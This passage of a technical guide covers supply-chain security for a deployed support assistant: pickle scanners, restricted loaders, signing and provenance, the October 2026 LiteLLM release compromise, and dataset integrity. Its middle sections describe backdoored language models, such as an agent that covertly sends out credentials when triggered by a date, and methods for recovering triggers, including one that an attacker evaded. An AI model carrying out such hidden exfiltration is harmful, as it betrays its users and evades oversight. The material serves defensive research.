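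| DITTO | A language model judges how the file uses each function | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner could analyse. PickleScan's perfect score therefore leaves out seven malicious files that none of the three older scanners could read. A build should treat an unreadable file as a failed check, since a script that looks only for the word "malicious" in the scanner's output would accept the file.

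Hugging Face uses PickleScan and other tools, and false alarms are a serious problem there too. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a scan result in the popular new repositories, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use a standard Python function for looking up part of an object, which attackers sometimes use too. The researchers didn't inspect every file in the other two groups, so popular models could still contain malware. A team that blocked everything marked "caution" or worse would reject about a third of the files.

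DITTO reduces false alarms by following what happens to each function after the file imports it. It simulates the loading process without running any risky step, discards the routine parts and gives the rest to a language model. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the other tools. In 7 of 20 false alarms, the language model described the file's behaviour as harmless but labelled the file malicious. The PyFEX paper also reports this error in package scanning.

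DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model does the judging. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. A team that uses such a scanner should add the language model to its dependency graph and retest the scanner on known malicious files if the provider replaces that model.

### Permitting only what a library needs

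A restricted loader checks each function as the file loads and blocks any that isn't on a permitted list. PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, has been its default since version 2.6. It uses the same list for every model, so it rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained at least one model that the weights-only unpickler couldn't load. Some libraries turn the protection off to avoid this problem. Flair, a text-processing library, does so in its own loading function, so developers who rely on PyTorch's default may not be protected.

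PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, writes a separate list for each library. It works from the library's source code and never needs to see the program that trained the model:

1. Start with the class of object that the library should produce, such as a text tagger, and put it in a queue.
2. Take a class from the queue. If it has its own method for rebuilding itself, allow pickle files to import and call the function that the method names, and add the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
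3. If it has no such method, allow files to import the class, and add its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

PickleBall produces a list of functions and classes that a file can import and a shorter list of functions it can call. For sentence-transformers, a popular library for embedding models, it permits 1,087 imports and 61 calls. During loading, PickleBall replaces anything outside the import list with an inert placeholder that raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets models load even if they contain unusual but unimportant leftovers, such as records of their training settings.

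The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. They counted a harmless model as accepted only if it loaded and gave the same answer to a test input as it did without restrictions.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for forbidden actions | 44 | 252 |
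| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 | 236 |
| PyTorch's weights-only unpickler | One permitted list for all models | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall stopped 100% of the malicious models and accepted 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 models labelled malicious was harmless, which barely changes either figure.

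Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall rejected, 44 came from two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO, which uses inconsistent names for its components. PickleBall accepted 182 of the 189 harmless models (96%) from the other 14 libraries. The assistant's team doesn't use image recognition, so it could expect an acceptance rate closer to 96% than to the overall rate.

Creating a list of permitted functions took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it slowed pickle loading by a median of 1.75%. But Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. An attacker might also do harm using only permitted functions, although they knew of no such attack.

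The team may not need PickleBall for the embedding model. PyTorch's loader accepted all 76 sentence-transformers models in the test, so it would probably accept this one if the research group published it only as a pickle file.

### Loading in isolation

The team should first load any new model on a machine with no passwords and no network connection, like the one it uses for installing packages. There it can convert a pickle file to safetensors and ask the model some test questions. It then copies only the converted weights to its private registry, so production servers never need to open the original file. It also records the weights' digest and deletes the isolated machine.

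### Backdoors in the weights

None of these checks can detect a backdoor that an attacker has trained into the weights, because a file with poisoned weights can still be a valid safetensors file.

*SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor in an agent, a model that can use tools. The paper fine-tunes an open-weight model on pairs of conversations that are identical except for the system date and one extra action. When the date is in 2026, the agent answers the user normally but also makes a hidden tool call that sends out credentials. A customer would see nothing wrong, and a filter on incoming messages wouldn't help because the trigger is an ordinary date that the system supplies. *SilentCall* recommends inspecting the agent's tool calls while it runs, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. The support assistant could apply a simple version by rejecting any call to the repair firm that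 contains more than a booking needs.

### Searching for the trigger

To find a backdoor before deployment, the team would have to find its trigger or some other trace of it. Guessing is impractical if the trigger is a phrase, because a typical model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), which allows 125 trillion possible three-token sequences.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that recovers part of the trigger from a backdoored model. Such a model tends to repeat text from its training data, especially the poisoned examples, when given only the special markers from its chat template. The scanner extracts suspicious phrases from this text and tests each one. It looks for phrases that the model attends to almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and that make it give one fixed response where its answers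 would normally vary. An approximate phrase is often enough, because many backdoors can be activated by part of their trigger.

Microsoft tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, a range that would include the assistant's 8-billion-parameter base model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. The scanner also has more trouble detecting backdoors that produce varied output, such as insecure code. It needs a model's weights, so it can't examine the hosted fallback model.

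Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a larger test in *ToxScreen* (2026), with about 800 backdoored models of between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Their most successful method added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to a set of test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found it.

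The result is less encouraging than it sounds because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. They showed that a trigger often stands out when tested, but a defender might never test the right phrase if the trigger is long. Some models also misbehaved in response to almost anything. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the answer, so a high rank did not help identify the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway, and a team could reasonably reject it without finding a backdoor.

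Finding phrases similar to a backdoor's trigger can also be useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a 7-billion-parameter model with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them activated the backdoor, but an investigator who saw them would know what to try next.

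### Reading the weights without running the model

The team might prefer not to run a suspicious model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made. The method needs the original base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it. In simplified form, it gives each token k the score

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖,

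where ΔW is the difference between a group of the suspect's weights and the same weights in a trusted model, and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network. A high score means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the model processes the token.

Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so Khilar compares each score with the clean versions:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k).

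Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among the clean versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method identified a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with roughly 360 million parameters each.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained two backdoors with an added penalty for a high score on the trigger. Both backdoors still worked every time, but the method recovered neither. The experiments also don't show that the method would work on a model as large as the assistant's.

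Large models have been a persistent problem for this approach. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a research programme begun in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. It concludes that analysing weights works best on smaller models when clean models are available for comparison, and significantly less well on large, complex ones. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the programme's most successful method, but it needs much more computing power. The report also calls complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. In Khilar's experiments, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights that the method examined were restored to their original values. If the team finds a backdoor in the base model, it should choose another model.

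### Adapters

Backdoors should be easier to find in an adapter than in a full model, because an adapter is much smaller and anyone with the base model can see exactly which weights it changes. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarised each adapter in 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier was 100% accurate on new adapters for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. According to Khilar, though, it needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned example adapters for each base model, and a small team won't have those for the base model it uses.

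*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using simple measures of the size of the weight changes. Khilar cites evidence that this kind of detection weakens on larger models. The chance that a poisoned adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one (50% for guessing) fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion.

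Comparing outputs may be more practical than inspecting weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of each adapter's weight changes and flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. When it read a comparison of outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48 and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters. The summary may partly explain the failure on weights, because the adapters changed only the model's attention layers and one of the summary's main tables covered a different part of the network.

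The assistant's team trains its own adapter, so it avoids the risk of loading a stranger's. But poisoned examples in the public support conversations could still teach the adapter a backdoor. The team should compare the base model's answers with and without the adapter before each release.

### Converted and compressed copies

People often share converted or compressed copies of popular models, and a copy may bring back a risk that the original publisher had removed. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file of training settings, although the developers had released the original models as safetensors. The assistant doesn't need that file, so the team can leave it out of the download.

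Conversion also changes the digest, so the team can't use digests to check someone else's converted copy against Example Lab's original. It is safer to download the original at the pinned commit, convert it in isolation and record the tool and settings. The inventory then needs an entry for the new file, with the original as its parent.

Compression doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes part of a model to make it smaller. Removing half the attention components cut the success rate of backdoors that disable refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also cut the models' score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that make answers hostile were harder to remove. At the most extreme setting, 90%, they worked more often than before pruning, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. These results may not apply to quantisation,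 a more common compression method that stores each number in the model less precisely.

The team should test the compressed file it will deploy, with the adapter attached, even if it has already tested the original. Fine-tuning can matter as much as compression. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning a model activates its backdoor. The base model could therefore pass every test when the team downloads it and misbehave only after the team has trained its adapter.

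## Verifying where an artifact came from

The digest in the assistant's lockfile shows that a package hasn't changed since the team pinned it. It doesn't show who made the package or which source code they used. Signatures and provenance attestations can show some of this, and the team can check both automatically during the build. But in October 2026 attackers got LiteLLM's official release pipeline to build and sign a malicious version, so the team needs to know what each kind of evidence proves.

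### Digital signatures

To sign files, a publisher first generates a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who might want to check a signature. The publisher's software signs a package by computing the package's digest and combining it with the private key. To check the signature, the team's software runs a calculation on the digest of the file it downloaded, the signature and the public key, which succeeds only if all three match. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

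A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file. That person could have stolen the key, and the signature does not show how the file was built.

The team also needs the right public key. If it downloads the key from the same place as the package, an attacker who controls that place can replace both. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* reduces this risk by linking to the key at a fixed commit in the project's repository, where nobody can replace it.

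### Keyless signing

A private key that a project uses for years is worth stealing. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, makes long-lived keys unnecessary by tying each signature to an identity instead. For a release built on GitHub, it works like this:

1. The release workflow generates a temporary key pair.
2. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that identifies its repository, file and branch.
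3. The workflow sends the token and the temporary public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token and issues a certificate linking the key to the workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The workflow signs the artifact's digest and discards the private key.
5. The workflow adds the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log.

The certificate has usually expired by the time the team checks the signature, so Sigstore also supplies a trusted timestamp to show that the certificate was valid when the artifact was signed. Sigstore's log, Rekor, is append-only. The digest of its current state depends on every earlier entry, so its operators can't change or delete an old entry without leaving evidence. A project can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

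A valid keyless signature proves that a particular workflow signed this file at a particular time. The team has to trust GitHub and Sigstore to identify workflows correctly, and the signature doesn't show what code the workflow was given.

LiteLLM has signed its container images this way since 15 November 2026. The verification command in its guide specifies the expected workflow identity, `release.yml` on the main branch of the `project-releaser` repository, and GitHub's address as the expected token issuer. The guide recommends giving the exact identity instead of a loose pattern, so that a signature from any other workflow or branch fails verification.

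### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation adds a signed description of the build. Many attestations use a format from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps that produce software. An in-toto statement contains the name and digest of the artifact, the type of claim, and the claim itself. For provenance, the claim identifies the service that ran the build, the instructions it followed, and the source code it used.

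The framework can also link several steps, because each step's record contains the digests of its input and output files. If the digest of the compiler's output differs from that of the packaging step's input, someone changed the file in between.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades builds by how hard their attestations are to fake.

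| Build level | Requirement | What a forger would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher supplies provenance, with or without a signature | Write a false description |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Attack the build service or its signing process |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code | Find a way through the service's isolation |

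These levels measure confidence in the description, so a level 3 build of malicious source code produces an accurate attestation for a malicious package. The description can also be incomplete, because even at level 3 SLSA requires build services to make only a best effort to list everything the build fetched. A separate SLSA track grades how a project controls changes to its source code.

### Checking the gateway library

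Suppose the assistant's gateway library is an open-source project called Example Gateway, whose maintainers publish signed provenance with each release. Before the first installation, the team writes down what it expects. For version 2.4.0, the list might look like this.

| Check | Written expectation | What the team compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Signed by `release.yml` on the main branch of example/gateway | The certificate on the attestation |
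| Digest | The digest of the downloaded file | The digest in the attestation |
| Builder | A server that GitHub runs | The build service in the attestation |
| Source repository | github.com/example/gateway | The source in the attestation |
| Revision | The commit tagged v2.4.0, which is also on the main branch | The commit in the attestation |

The signature comes first because anyone could have written the other values in an unsigned attestation. The digest comes next because a genuine attestation might belong to a different package. An attacker could place the attestation from version 2.3.9 beside a malicious package, and the attestation's signature would still be valid. The builder check rejects a package that a maintainer built on a laptop, where malware could have altered it. The last two checks reject a package built from somebody's copy of the repository or from a branch that no one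 reviewed.

The team should take its expectations from the project's documentation and earlier releases, and store them in its own repository. A package manager can't supply them because it has no record of which source the team intended to use. If a script reads the expected repository from the attestation, it compares the attestation with itself, and the check always passes.

Legitimate releases sometimes fail these checks. LiteLLM's users had to change their settings twice in a month, once for a new key and once for keyless signing. If a check fails, the team should keep the previous version and confirm the change through another channel, such as the project's documentation, before editing its expectations. Many packages have no attestation, so the team also needs a rule for them. A sensible rule is to accept them if they pass the other checks, but to stop the build if a project that used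 to publish attestations releases a version without one.

The team can repeat the signature check at deployment. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, Sigstore's Policy Controller rejects any image without a matching signature. LiteLLM warns that an image passes if it matches any permitted signer, so a team that adds the new identity but leaves an old key in the policy still accepts everything signed with that key. Google's Binary Authorization can't check LiteLLM's keyless signatures, and Amazon's cloud doesn't natively check signatures of this kind when it deploys a container. On either cloud, a team that uses Kubernetes can install the Policy Controller, and a team that uses another of the provider's container services can run the check in its deployment pipeline. The assistant's team should also sign its own finished image, so that production accepts only images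 from its own build.

### Rebuilding the package

All of these checks rely on the build service. The team could check the service's output by rebuilding the package from the same source and comparing digests. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who runs the same instructions on the same source with the same tools gets identical bits.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for mundane reasons. A compiler may insert the current time or the name of the folder it ran in, and an archiving tool may store files in whatever order the disk returned them. Developers can fix most of these problems by setting a constant date, sorting the files and pinning the versions of the build tools. Several people can then rebuild a release independently, and an attacker would have to compromise all of their machines in the same way to go unnoticed.

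A matching rebuild proves that the package came from the stated source, but somebody still has to review that source. Few small teams will rebuild all their dependencies, but the gateway library may be worth rebuilding because it handles the assistant's passwords for model providers.

### Signing model files

The base model arrives as a folder of files. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB. In April 2025 OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a tool for signing such folders. The tool computes a digest for each file, puts the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest.

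If the base model has four weight files and six small ones, its manifest contains ten digests, totaling 320 bytes. Signing it takes almost no time. Nearly all the work is reading the 16 GB to compute the digests, which software can do for several files at once. To verify the model, the team recomputes the digests and checks the signature on the manifest. If a file is missing, altered or extra, the check fails, and the team can see which file caused it.

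Signing the whole folder also protects the configuration and the chat template, which the weights' digests don't cover.

The tool can use a stored key or Sigstore. If Example Lab signs its model, the team knows the files came from someone who controls Example Lab's signing identity. The team learns nothing about the training data from the signature, and a model with a backdoor can have a valid one. If the team converts or compresses the weights, it should first verify the original's signature, then sign the result under its own identity.

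### Why retraining rarely gives the same bits

Someone can check a package's origin by rebuilding it and comparing digests. The equivalent check for a model, training it again, rarely works, even for the people who trained the model and still have all the data.

One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then adding 1 gives 1. If −100,000,000 and 1 are added first, the exact result is −99,999,999, which the format rounds to −100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. The differences are usually tiny, but they accumulate because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

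Training also uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data. The team can reproduce these numbers by recording the seed and reusing it. It can also tell PyTorch to use only deterministic methods, which are often slower. Even then, PyTorch's developers don't promise identical results on a different type of chip or with a different version of the software.

The assistant's team might be able to retrain its small adapter to identical bits on the same machine. It couldn't retrain the base model this way because it lacks Example Lab's data and hardware. If someone retrained a model and got a different digest, they couldn't tell from the mismatch whether the cause was rounding or tampering. The alternative is to record the training as it happens, in a way that the person training the model can't easily falsify.

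### Recording training as it happens

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that does this. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs. It then writes a signed in-toto record and a signed CycloneDX inventory. The developer can't log in to the training machine or run their own code on it, so they can't easily train on a different dataset and still get a record with the original dataset's digest.

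The recording took an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, regardless of how long the training lasted. That is about 3% of the training time for the shortest jobs, which took 13 seconds, and less than 0.2% for the longest, which took 231 seconds. The jobs trained small models on a computer with a consumer graphics card. Larger files take longer to hash. At 1 GB a second, the assistant's 16 GB base model would take about 16 seconds, which is still a small fraction of the time most fine-tuning takes.

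The platform's greater drawback is that it supports only classification and regression on images and tables, using the TensorFlow library, so the assistant's team couldn't train its adapter there. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe the platform as a proof of concept and a reference design. The team could copy the main idea by training on a server that records the digests and signs them with a key that the training code can't read.

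The record is only as reliable as the platform. A stolen signing key or an escape from the container would let someone produce false records. The platform also doesn't check datasets for poisoned examples. It runs Trivy on its own container images, so an AIBoMGen operator would have needed to check for the malicious Trivy release in March.

A customer who doesn't want to rely on the platform's operator could ask for records backed by hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's administrator can't read or alter, and the chip can sign a measurement of the program running there. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe three systems that use security hardware. Atlas uses Intel's version of the protected area and writes each step of training to a log. Laminator produces signed cards that describe a model's properties. AICert uses a separate security chip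 to link the training settings and the dataset's digests to the finished weights.

AICert would probably suit the assistant best because it supports fine-tuning, though only inside a container that its developers have prepared. All three need particular hardware, which adds cost and ties the team to certain suppliers. Researchers have also found flaws that leak information from Intel's protected areas, so the hardware makes falsification harder but not impossible. A hardware-backed training record would also be accurate even if the training data were poisoned.

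### From data to deployment

A record of one training run covers only part of a model's history. The assistant's adapter is trained on the support conversations, then packaged into the container image, which is deployed to the production servers. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose connecting such stages with signed statements.

The dataset gets a signed record with its digest, source and licence, and the training code gets another that includes its SBOM. The record for the adapter refers to both, and the record for the running assistant refers to the adapter and to the code that runs it. Anyone with the records can trace the production system back to the dataset, checking a signature and a digest at each step. If someone reports a flaw in a training library, the team can also trace forward to every model trained with that library.

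Safronov and colleagues claim that these records help detect data poisoning. This is true only if an attacker alters the dataset after its provider signs it, so that the digests no longer match. All the checks pass if the poisoned examples were there before signing. The paper's comparison of TAIBOM with existing formats is based on what each format can express and doesn't measure how well TAIBOM works in practice.

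Revocation and dataset size remain open problems. If the provider discovers that the support conversations were poisoned, it needs a way to cancel its signed statement and everyone else's that relied on it, and TAIBOM doesn't yet have one. For datasets of up to several petabytes, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing digests of only a sample of the data, which saves time but can miss small changes. If the provider signs a random 1% of the blocks and an attacker alters 50 blocks, the chance that the sample includes none of the altered blocks is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

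### The October 2026 LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's official pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Two days later the company released its own analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), co-written by its security director, Oliver Jensen. It traces the attack to a mistake in May.

On 27 May someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a running copy of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

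The agents needed access to GitHub to propose changes, so the company had given the platform a token from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner, with no limits on what the token could do. On 10 October, more than four months after the leak, attackers used the master key to enter the platform and took the token, which gave them control of all the company's repositories. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm their identity again before a sensitive action, but this type of token bypasses that step.

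The attackers then added workflows to branches of internal repositories to make the build system send them its secrets. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the security company Socket also found these workflows. The attackers obtained tokens from two engineers with permission to maintain the code, and were mainly interested in keys for AI model providers.

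Next, the attackers targeted `project-releaser`, the repository that contains LiteLLM's release workflow. They proposed a change that would make the workflow fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. `project-releaser` had strict approval rules, and they couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to turn off the rules and pushed the change themselves.

A release normally needed one authorised engineer to start it and a special account to approve it. That account worked only from a physical device in the company's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to release bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers used one stolen token for each role. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let them remove the rule anyway, and believes they used separate accounts to look less suspicious in the logs.

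The malicious release appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze it by 13:23. Dealing with the container images took until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to the container registry. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` also pointed to malicious images during this time. A server set to download `latest` could therefore have installed the malware without anyone choosing version 1.107.0.

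*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes three files added to the package. They ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM. One part of the code stole cloud credentials, browser passwords, and the model providers' keys stored in LiteLLM's database. Another contacted the attackers every hour for new code to run.

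### Which checks would have caught it

It is unclear whether version 1.107.0 had a provenance attestation. When the company rebuilt its pipeline after the March attack, Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* listed SLSA provenance only as a plan.

An accurate attestation might not have exposed the malicious repository either. GitHub's standard provenance records the repository and commit of the workflow that ran. LiteLLM's workflow is in `project-releaser` and fetches the main code from elsewhere, so the standard attestation would list `project-releaser` as the source of both genuine and malicious releases. Users could detect the switch only if the attestation also included the address the workflow fetched the code from and they compared it with a written record of the expected address.

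The table shows how the available checks would probably have turned out.

| Check | Result for 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| Lockfile with an earlier version | Helps, because the build keeps installing the earlier version |
| Three-day cooldown | Helps, because PyPI froze the release in under two hours |
| Signature on the container image | Passes, because LiteLLM's pipeline signed it |
| Identity of the release workflow | Passes, because the attackers used the official workflow |
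| Source repository | Fails only if the attestation includes where the workflow fetched the code |
| Comparison with the public source | Fails, because no public commit contains the malicious files |
| Search for new files that run when Python starts | Fails, because the package added two |

The comparison with the source would have revealed several problems. LiteLLM's tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit whose settings listed the version as 1.108.0. The published source archive matched a different commit, made almost two hours later, except for edits to five files. One edit added a line so that the build tool would include the `cook` folder, which held the malware.

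A naive comparison would have caused false alarms, though. Singh found that four of the five edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier, clean releases. A team would have to exclude those known differences and inspect the rest. It would also have to examine the package that pip installs, because the attackers left the `cook` folder out of the source archive. Someone who scanned only the archive would have found one odd line and no malware.

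The last check in the table takes less work. Python processes files ending in `.pth` and a file called `sitecustomize.py` when it starts, and very few libraries need to add either. The malicious version 1.82.8 in March also used a `.pth` file. The assistant's build could unpack each new package without installing it and stop if it finds a file of either kind that the team hasn't already approved.

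### Why the hardening after March wasn't enough

In March the attackers had uploaded their packages directly with stolen PyPI credentials. LiteLLM's new pipeline addressed this well. Dholakia describes a separate repository for releases, short-lived PyPI credentials available only to the release workflow, and signed container images. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog guide from after the March attack, claimed that PyPI's short-lived credentials eliminate "the attack vector entirely". That was reasonable for a stolen upload token, but the October attackers could make the official workflow upload packages for them.

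According to Wang's account, the approval rules, the release workflow and individual engineers' permissions were all settings in one GitHub organisation, and one token could change all of them. This makes it hard to accept LiteLLM's statement, on the day of the attack, that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The company later warned that some of its early beliefs were wrong. The controls did slow the attackers down and force them into a more conspicuous step, but nobody reacted to it in time.

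Requiring the office device might not have stopped the attack, because an owner could have removed that requirement as well. A stronger design would put at least one approval outside GitHub, for example by having PyPI hold a release until a person confirms it through a separate account. More basic measures would also have stopped the attack, which depended on a leaked key that still worked after four months and an experimental tool with far more access than its job required.

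### What the company changed

The company's first response was to lock its public registries, remove every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was sure of, and begin replacing every token for every internal system and supplier. On 23 October it also replaced the key that signed its container images. LiteLLM tells users to trust the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0, so they have to check an older image's publication date as well as its signature.

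The move to keyless signing in November removes that difficulty for future releases, since there is no stored key to steal. Keyless signing wouldn't have stopped the October attack, though. Users now check that the signing identity is the release workflow in `project-releaser`, and the attackers had changed what that workflow built. Their images would have received certificates with the correct identity and passed the recommended check.

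LiteLLM has also taken part in a security review by Trail of Bits and opened a private registry for urgent fixes. Both should help with flaws in the code, but neither directly addresses an intruder with an owner's access to GitHub. Replacing all the tokens does address that, as long as the company promptly cancels the next key that leaks.

### Authentic doesn't mean safe

An authentic artifact comes from its apparent publisher through the expected process, but it isn't necessarily safe. The signed container image of LiteLLM 1.107.0 stole passwords, even though it was authentic as far as its signature could show. Safronov and colleagues make the same distinction for TAIBOM, where "trusted" means that the signatures and records are in order, on the assumption that the people who signed them were honest and competent.

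A malicious artifact can also have a valid signature even if no credentials were stolen. The person who put the backdoor in XZ Utils in 2024 had spent years becoming one of its trusted maintainers and was entitled to publish releases. A signature check would have confirmed that the backdoored releases came from a real maintainer.

Defenders of provenance can reply that it still removes easier routes of attack. If a project publishes attestations and its users check them, an attacker with a stolen upload token can no longer publish a release from their own computer that passes the checks. The attacker has to take over the project's repository or build service instead, which is harder and leaves more traces. The October attackers spent 11 days inside LiteLLM's systems, changed protected settings and used three people's tokens, whereas the March attack needed only a password from one compromised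 build. The reply is convincing only where users check the attestations, because publishing them doesn't by itself prevent anyone from installing a malicious release.

Provenance can also make an investigation faster. Singh identified the altered files on the day of the attack by comparing digests from the published source archive with the project's public history. An attestation recording the true source would have replaced much of that work with a single lookup. The assistant's team gets this benefit only if it stores the attestations it has verified with the matching entries in its inventory. If a project later announces that its release workflow was compromised between two dates, the team can search for everything that workflow built in that period, including packages that no scanner has flagged yet.

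## Checking training data and retrieval data

A signed training record can show which dataset the team used for the adapter, but not whether the dataset was fit to use. Some datasets are only lists of links to other people's websites, so they change in a way that packages and model files don't. The team's checks depend on the form in which the data arrives.

| Form | Example | How it can change |
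|---|---|---|
| Stored files | The public support conversations used to train the adapter | The publisher uploads a new version, or someone alters a copy |
| List of web addresses | Links to photos of appliances, which the team might use if it added image recognition | Whoever controls an address can replace the photo |
| Searchable collection | The manuals in the document index | Someone adds, edits or removes a document while the assistant is in service |

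### Digests for stored files

Suppose the support conversations consist of two data files and a licence. The team lists their digests in a manifest, as for a signed model folder, and sorts the list by filename so that the same files always produce the same manifest. It then computes a digest of the manifest. At the next build, it repeats these steps and compares the results. The values shown here are invented and shortened.

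| File | Digest at approval | Digest at the next build |
|---|---|---|
| LICENSE | 51c0… | 51c0… |
| conversations-1.jsonl | a83e… | a83e… |
| conversations-2.jsonl | 7f12… | e09b… |
| Manifest | c4d7… | 18fa… |

The last row is enough to stop the build, and the rows above it show which file changed. The team should keep the approved manifest digest in its code repository, away from the data, because an attacker who can alter the stored conversations may also be able to rewrite the manifest beside them. The rewritten manifest won't match the digest in the repository.

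A matching digest proves that the team has the same data as before, but not that the data was clean. *Trainwreck* (2023) describes an attack that damages image classifiers through barely visible changes to their training images. It recommends keeping a copy of the data that is guaranteed to be clean and comparing digests with that copy. Comparing digests is easy, but it is hard to guarantee that data collected by strangers is clean.

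### Buying part of a dataset

The image dataset LAION-5B originally contained 5.8 billion web addresses with captions, but no images. Storing the images would take several hundred terabytes, and distributing them could infringe copyright. Each user therefore downloads them from the original websites, perhaps years after the dataset's publisher last checked them.

If a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. The dataset's list still pairs that address with the original caption, so a model trained on a fresh download learns to connect the caption with the new image.

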